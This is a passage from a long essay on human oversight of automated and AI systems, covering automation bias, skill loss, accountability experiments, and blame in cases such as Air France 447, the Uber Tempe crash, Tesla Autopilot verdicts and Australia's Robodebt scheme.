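Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails.

People searching for something are also more likely to miss it when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. This is a problem for the agency with the better software, whose caseworker used to find false flags often but can now confirm thirty files in a row without finding one.

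People also lose awareness of the wider situation. A person who controls a process keeps a mental picture of its current state and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine does not have that time, so she has to act on very little information. In the benefits office, a caseworker who only reviews scores may never hear that a large local employer has changed its payday, which he would have known if he had investigated claims himself.

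Automating only part of the work may be a partial remedy. Researchers had assumed that a medium degree of automation would keep people involved while still helping them, and the experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* partly support this. People had trouble returning to manual control only after using the most highly automated aid, but automation bias appeared with every aid, including the least automated one.

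### Losing skill through disuse

Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how hard and when to act. Bainbridge described an operator who takes control of a plant again after only monitoring it for some time. He overcorrects, the plant swings back and forth, and he cannot tell whether the fault lies in the plant or in his own actions. Knowledge also fades without use, she wrote, like a school subject that people have not thought about since the exam. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills by hand, and that the next generation would lack them.

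Some of the best evidence of skill loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI.

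The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI during those months, so something else may have changed. Their total number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which may have left them more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than without AI in the first. If lost skill were the whole explanation, one would expect AI to make up for more of the loss, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

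Other studies are more encouraging. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients when they used AI and 46.6 per cent when they did not. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors, although they compared only six doctors. AI may help beginners learn to recognise adenomas while making experts' own searches less thorough. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on long-term effects as scarce and notes that recent studies in ordinary practice have questioned the benefits of AI detection.

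A hospital that always has working AI may still benefit overall, even if its doctors lose skill. The loss matters when the system breaks down, and also when it is running but misses an adenoma, because the doctor then has to find the adenoma unaided.

### From control rooms to language models

Research on older automation is good evidence about human attention and memory, which have not changed much since 1983. It is weaker evidence about how often people will catch a language model's errors, because those errors are so different. The students in the NASA experiment could have caught each wrong instruction by glancing at an instrument that was always right. A lawyer checking a model's summary of a contract has no such instrument and may have to read the contract herself.

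Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", since an operator may overlook a gradual decline until it is too late. Language models often don't, because a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias worse, but found no studies that tested it directly. Models also change between versions, so someone who has learned to look for invented references in one version may miss a subtler mistake in the next.

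Unlike the students with their aid, a person using a language model can ask it to explain an answer or point to the relevant passage. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that explanations help mainly when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided. By that standard, a page number is probably more useful to the lawyer than three paragraphs of reasoning.

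In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked on six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

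In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether anyone missed an error.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied whether people who use AI learn enough to supervise it. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that programmers need when they review AI-written code. Bainbridge worried that people would lose skills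 they already had, but these results suggest that using AI can also keep people from learning new ones.

### People who disagree with the machine

People do not always defer to automation. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whichever source it came from, which the researchers call selective adherence.

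Selective adherence could be worse than blind trust for some claimants. If caseworkers overrule the software for people they sympathise with and follow it for people they already suspect, wrongful suspensions will fall mostly on the second group. But the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more careful.

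The Dutch experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert. People may accept advice from both without checking it, so the experiments do not rule out the kind of automation bias Skitka measured.

People sometimes reject an automated system's output when it is wrong. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) discusses a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of an American child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about each case.

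People also reject correct advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Having to check a computer can also make people perform worse. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

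### Whether accountability makes people check

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) again used simulated flights, this time to test whether people check more carefully when they have to answer for their mistakes. Participants who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit. This matters in the benefits office, where the caseworker answers to his manager for how many files he closes, not for how many of his confirmations were right.

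The results were weaker with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots probably feel more accountable and also check more. Perhaps an experimenter's instructions add little for pilots who already expect an airline and a regulator to question them.

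Accountability may help most when a system is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than the others only when the researchers did not hold them accountable.

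In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) points out that the researcher in the earlier experiments was present and acted as an authority figure, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A caseworker does the job for years, mostly without anyone watching. Wilkins also cites a review that found accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience. If the caseworker knows that his manager likes to see confirmations, having to answer to her could make him check less.

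### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. He argues that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any complaint about its software by pointing to the official who checks it. The policies can also shift responsibility from the agencies and developers who chose the system to front-line staff.

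"Unable" is too strong if it means that people never catch errors, since the hotline staff and radiologists with long experience caught some. But Green needs only the weaker claim that people catch too few errors to make a bad system acceptable, and the evidence for that is good. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

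A caseworker who catches one wrongful suspension in three is better than no caseworker if the agency would have used the software either way. Green argues that the agency might not have been able to use it without the promise of human review. If parliament approved the software only because someone would check its decisions, claimants are now subject to the software without most of the protection parliament expected.

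**Training.** Employers can teach people about automation bias, and the EU's AI Act will require training for those who oversee high-risk systems. In a second NASA experiment, Skitka found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense because a trained person can remember to question an instruction, but when the machine misses a problem, it gives her no instruction to question. The doctors in Pakistan had much longer training and still followed bad advice.

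Bainbridge would probably have recommended practice rather than lectures. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or on a simulator if that was impractical. The benefits office could do this at little expense by having the caseworker investigate a few claims each day before he sees their scores. This would maintain his skill, though it would not make him more attentive during the rest of the day.

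**Workload.** More time would help a caseworker who has 72 seconds for each file. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people with other tasks were poor at noticing when an automated system failed, but they did much better when monitoring was their only task. Having too little to do also weakens attention, as Mackworth's half-hour limit shows. To avoid both problems, an agency would have to give its caseworkers fewer files and more to do on each one, which would remove much of the saving that justified the software.

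**Planted errors.** Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and tell the screener afterwards which ones were fake. This measures how much screeners miss and also makes targets less rare. Suppose three of every 100 files at the benefits agency have wrong flags. If the agency added seven files with deliberately wrong flags to every 100 real ones, the caseworker would see ten wrong flags in 107 files, or about one in eleven instead of one in 33.

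Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer's rate of failure, because the operator would stop trusting it. The agency could avoid some of this by telling the caseworker which errors were planted as soon as he had dealt with them. It could also keep the planted errors out of ordinary work. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The sessions worked by making people more willing to report a target, not by making them better at telling targets from non-targets. A caseworker who practised this way would therefore catch more wrong flags but also reject more correct ones.

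Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's second experiment, where crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Showing people the machine's advice only in some cases may help more. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that were especially likely to mislead clinicians, and estimated that withholding those outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent. A hospital would still have to test this estimate.

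Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. This addresses the political part of his argument better than training or lighter workloads do, because the agency could no longer use the caseworker's presence as an excuse for not testing whether he catches errors.

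Such a review could still become a formality. Bauer observes that a regulator can easily see whether an agency has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer can catch a mistake. That ability can also decline after the approval, as the Polish doctors' detection rate may have, so the agency would have to keep measuring it. If tests with planted errors show that the caseworker catches one wrong flag in three, about two wrongful suspensions will remain in every 100 flags. The reviewers should approve the software only if they would accept that many wrongful suspensions.

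## When the operator is blamed for the system's failure

Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers approve the software, knowing that the caseworker will miss most of its wrong flags. He confirms one of them, and the claimant loses her benefits and then her home. When a newspaper reports her case, the agency can truthfully reply that an official confirmed the suspension and that the log has his name on it. He did make a mistake, but the agency expected such mistakes when it approved the software.

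### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares an operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside do not take the full force. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense.

Unlike most scapegoating, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. Elish's best example is how regulators certify autopilots. Under the American standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts as the pilot's alone, even though decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly.

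An operator can also deserve the blame, even when that is convenient for the company. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the driver had overridden the car's automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Unless something else explains why the driver did that, the driver is not a moral crumple zone.

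Many accidents fall between these two. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. But the control room did not show the water level directly, and the tank they used to judge it stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish notes that people usually use the phrase "human error" to mean the operators' errors and not the designers'.

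Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 machine gave patients radiation overdoses, its technicians could only have known from patients who complained of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate causes other than the operator.

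### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's computers normally override any command that would make it stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. On this flight, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode that gives pilots more direct control but does not protect them from stalling.

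One of the junior pilots pulled back on his stick, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. Every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, but this one kept trying to climb. The other pilot pushed forward at times, but neither man could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

The stall warning then became misleading. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, but it reached 41. The computer treated that reading as invalid, so the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the angle came back into the range the computer accepted and the warning started again. Raising the nose, which was the wrong action, silenced it. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

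The pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected, and the stall warning was correct at first, but they lacked practice. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where they monitored more than they flew. Airbus, meanwhile, had known about problems with this type of tube since at least 2002, according to an investigation cited in AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

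The French investigators' 2012 report named a combination of causes, including the aircraft's warnings, the crew's training and the crew's responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish quotes a CNN story that described their "total loss of cognitive control" and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and begun to replace the tubes. American law similarly makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, and courts have upheld this even though computers now do most of the flying.

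The French courts took 17 years to reach a different view. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter because it could not establish that their mistakes had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The appeal court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and had not informed crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for it. The presiding judge said "nothing can be held against" the pilots. Each company must pay the maximum fine of €225,000, which makes a total of about €2,000 for each person who died. Both companies said they would appeal.

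"Solely and entirely" seems too strong. Before 2009, crews of other Airbus jets had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely, so the frozen tubes did not make a crash inevitable. But the court held that the pilots were not to blame for any errors they made, because nobody had prepared them for such a complex failure. That is a reasonable use of the knowledge condition, and it suggests that the early coverage did treat the pilots as Elish describes.

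### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus and Motorcoach News. Each time it reclassified her, it reset its tracking, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's way. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow down gently. The article puts the alert to Vasquez about 0.2 seconds before the impact. At 40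 miles an hour, a car travels less than four metres in that time.

Nobody could have responded to that alert, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. She had been looking down for long periods. Police said her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another phone.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. A rough calculation supports this. At the car's speed of about 43 miles an hour (19 metres a second), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop. To stop in time, the operator would have had to see Herzberg about three seconds before the impact.

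The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against the loss of vigilance that automation causes. Uber could have watched recordings of its drivers at work but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), and the unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which it told investigators was incompatible with its system. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

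Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez does seem to deserve some blame. A person cannot help it if her mind wanders after an hour of watching a car drive itself, but she can decide not to play a television show. Even if she was reading work messages, she knew she was supposed to be looking at the road.

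If a more conscientious driver had been on duty and had daydreamed at the same moment, Herzberg would still have died, and hardly anyone would think the driver a criminal. With enough cars on the road at night and one person in each, Uber could expect that sooner or later somebody would be looking away when the software failed. The decision to remove the second operator affected every car in the fleet, not only the one in which Vasquez was careless.

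A company is entitled to rely on a safeguard only if it has tested it. Uber paid Vasquez to be the safeguard but rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown whether its drivers were watching the road. It may have been fair to convict Vasquez of endangerment, but it was unfair that she was the only person to face charges.

### How people share out the blame

Elish chose which accidents to study, so her cases cannot show how often the public blames operators too much. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments in which people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the first one's errors. Usually one was a human and the other a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how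 much each had caused the death.

If the main driver was steering safely and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether it was a human or a machine. But if the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so that both made a mistake, they blamed the human more:

| Experiment | People who judged shared control | Extra blame for the human (points) |
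|---|---|---|
| 1. Written scenarios | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Written scenarios | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Realistic newspaper articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Having a human present made people more lenient towards the machine. In the first experiment, a machine driver scored 68 when another machine supervised it and 57 when a human did, although it made the same mistake both times.

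Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let manufacturers off too easily, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed instead. The average difference of 2.6 points in their fifth experiment, which had the largest and most representative sample, is not a strong reason for such rules, though there may be other good ones. The fifth experiment repeated the fourth with different people, so the much larger gap in the fourth may depend heavily on who took part.

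Avery (2021), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, found a far larger effect among Americans eligible for jury service. He studied handoffs, in which a car tells the human to take over and an accident follows. Thirty people each read 16 accident reports and placed the fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. Two other groups of 30 gave similar answers when they could blame the AI's developers (12.5) or the company (15.4) instead of the AI.

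The midpoint may not be the right answer, however. In some of the reports, the human had been driving for at least half an hour when the accident happened, so blaming her for it is hardly a bias.

Avery's experiment, in which 130 people considered a bail decision, is more convincing. In the scenario, a judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a black defendant, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and an audit later finds possible racial bias. When the recommendation came from an AI, the average was 37.6, meaning participants put more of the fault on the judge. When it came from a human expert, the average was 46.8, close to an even split. The judge did the same thing in both versions, so it is hard to see why he should deserve more blame when the recommendation came from an AI.

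Avery thinks jurors look for somebody capable of moral judgement. He doubts that they want to protect the technology, as Elish's metaphor might suggest. His participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to find more fault with whoever they rated higher.

In a final experiment with 80 people, he told half about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the rest. Expert witnesses might have a similar effect in court, but Avery's text said clearly that handoffs set people up for failure, which the other side would dispute in a real trial.

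Jurors may also blame a professional for disagreeing with a machine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whose patient had sued for a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. In the brain bleed case, 50 per cent sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The figures for cancer were 64 and 79 per cent.

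A warning from an AI system is evidence, and a doctor who ignores one for no good reason deserves more blame than a doctor who never received one. But if the system raises many false alarms, even a careful doctor must often overrule it and will sometimes be wrong. Participants in the brain-bleed case were more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) found something similar in a study of 2,000 adults. Doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give the standard treatment. When the AI advised an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave them no comparable protection.

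A radiologist who has read these studies has a selfish reason to report a bleed she does not believe is there. The patient may then need further tests, and the hospital loses some of the independent judgement it employs her for.

### When the machine or its maker takes the blame

People are willing to blame machines that act alone. In the second experiment by Awad and colleagues, a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 76, compared with about 60 for one that a human was supervising. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, whether the situation was harder for the vehicle or for the human. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Peng Liu and Yong Du, 2022) found that people blamed automation and its creators more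 for a crash the automation caused than they blamed a human who caused the same crash.

These results do not contradict Avery's. People seem to judge a machine harshly when it alone is at fault, and less harshly when they can also blame a person. If so, a company can make its product look better by putting an employee next to it, even one who cannot prevent accidents.

In 2025 a Miami jury put part of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla, even though the driver had plainly been careless. George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was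 badly injured.

Tesla had usually blamed the driver in such lawsuits, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. Tesla used the same defence against Benavides's estate, and also argued that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

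The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it in unsafe conditions and because it checked their attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. They also said that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much, according to a defence-side account by the law firm WSHB.

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation is $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company has to pay about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

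The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

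If the verdict survives, it will show that jurors can blame a careless driver and still ask what the manufacturer did to make carelessness more likely. These jurors heard two weeks of evidence on that question, whereas participants in an experiment read a few paragraphs.

### A test for fair blame

To judge an operator fairly, a court or an employer should ask about five things:

- *Time*: could a competent person have noticed the problem and acted before the harm occurred?
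- *Information*: could the operator see that something was wrong, and what it was?
- *Authority*: could she overrule or stop the system without having to fear punishment?
- *Training*: had anyone prepared her for this kind of failure and given her enough practice?
- *A realistic alternative*: was there something better that she could reasonably have done in her position?

The answers differ for the Air France pilots, Vasquez and the caseworker who has to clear 400 files a day:

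| | Air France pilots | Vasquez | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About four minutes | Probably enough, if she had watched the road | 72 seconds a file |
| Information | A stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse | A lit road in front of her | A score, without the payroll records |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | A "reject" button, but pressure to clear files |
| Training | Not for this failure at high altitude | Uber had told her to watch the road | Brief notes |
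| Alternative | Lower the nose, despite the alarm | Ignore her phones | Refuse to confirm files he cannot check, and risk his job |

An operator who did not meet one of these conditions may still be to blame if that was her own fault. Vasquez had almost no time to react when she looked up, but only because she had been looking down. If another person or organisation was responsible, they should take at least part of the blame. The agency sets the caseworker's workload, for example, and Air France decided what its pilots practised. If hardly any operator could meet one of the conditions, legislators can protect operators in advance, as Britain has by giving users of self-driving cars immunity for how the car drives.

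The last question is the hardest, because almost any alternative looks realistic after an accident. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommends a substitution test, which is to consider whether another person with the same training and experience would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. By this test, the Air France pilots were somewhat more to blame than the French judge allowed, because other crews had coped with frozen sensors, though perhaps not in such confusing conditions.

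The substitution test can also be too generous to the operator. If Uber had watched its recordings and found that most of its drivers looked at their phones, Vasquez would have been a typical driver, but she would still have known that she shouldn't look at hers. Uber would then have had even less excuse for leaving her alone in the car.

The agency can answer most of these questions before it switches the software on. If it finds that the caseworker cannot check the files properly, it should not discipline him later for failing to do so.

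## When an institution cannot say who decided or why

The benefits agency may fairly decide not to discipline the caseworker for the wrongful suspension, but the claimant still wants to know who stopped her payment and why. The caseworker refers her to the score, his manager refers her to the developer, and the developer replies that the agency chose the cut-off. All three answers are true. Lechterman's two conditions for accountability are that people agree on who owes an account to whom and by what standard, and that whoever owes the account is able to give it. The agency meets neither condition, even if nobody there is hiding anything.

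### Many hands

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the name "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of telling who contributed what to a joint decision. Like Bovens after him, he thought it best to judge each official on what she did. Blaming only the person at the top excuses everyone below her, and she may have known nothing. Blaming the organisation as a whole treats the official who objected like the one who pushed the plan through.

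Thompson also thought some common excuses are weak. A caseworker who confirms a flag he believes is wrong cannot excuse himself by saying that a colleague would have confirmed it anyway. An official who only gave advice may still share responsibility for the decision that followed.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and described three other barriers beside it:

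- *Many hands*: separate teams write parts of a program, which then depends on other companies' programs and hardware.
- *Bugs*: developers treat errors as a natural hazard of any large system, so nobody is at fault for one.
- *The computer as scapegoat*: once people have blamed the computer, they stop looking for a person.
- *Ownership without liability*: companies claim strong property rights over their software while their licences deny responsibility for the harm it does.

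### What learning systems make worse

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022), re-examines Nissenbaum's four barriers in light of machine learning, which has increased the number of hands involved. A developer may now take a model that another company trained on a third party's data and adapt it for a use that neither supplier intended. If the resulting system treats some claimants unfairly, the first company may have failed to state its model's limits, or the developer may have ignored them. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem, and they recommend audits at each stage of development instead of one at the end. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, by Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), points out a further difficulty with chains of AI agents, where errors can grow as one agent's output becomes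 the next one's input.

Machine learning has probably strengthened the excuse about bugs more than any other. A fault in an ordinary program is a mistake that somebody could have corrected, so calling it inevitable was often an evasion. But a learned model will sometimes be wrong however carefully people build it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the engineers can reply that it is performing as they promised, and if its accuracy then falls, they can call that a bug.

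The engineers' reply is correct about the system but leaves out their own role. People decided which data to collect, when to stop improving the model and which patients to use it on. Somebody also accepted 94 per cent as good enough, and the known error rate is a reason to ask that person why.

Learning systems also make better scapegoats, partly because people describe them as intelligent and partly because chance plays a role in training. Training a tumour-detection model on the same examples in a different order can noticeably change its performance. A developer could blame a missed tumour on this randomness, even though they could have trained the model several times and compared the results.

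Ownership without liability has changed least, since it comes from contracts, not statistics. But trade secrecy has become more harmful because outsiders usually have to test a learned model to find out what it does. Cooper and colleagues report that suppliers refuse to let independent auditors run such tests.

Each of these barriers can arise without machine learning. Two of the worst failures on record involved an averaging formula and an accounting system, and official inquiries have investigated both in far more detail than any AI system.

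### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who notes that it was "not technically an AI system". It worked in five steps:

1. The Department of Human Services obtained a person's income for a past period from the tax office.
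2. Its system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period.
3. It compared this assumed income with what the person had reported each fortnight.
4. If the assumed figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference.
5. If she did not explain it, the department decided that she owed a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is A$500. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 (a simplified rule), she appears to have received too much by

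0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 a fortnight,

which makes A$2,600 over the 13 fortnights. In fact she owes nothing.

The average is reliable only for someone whose income never changes, and many people on benefits do casual or seasonal work. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) said this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, some of it from their tax refunds and bank accounts.

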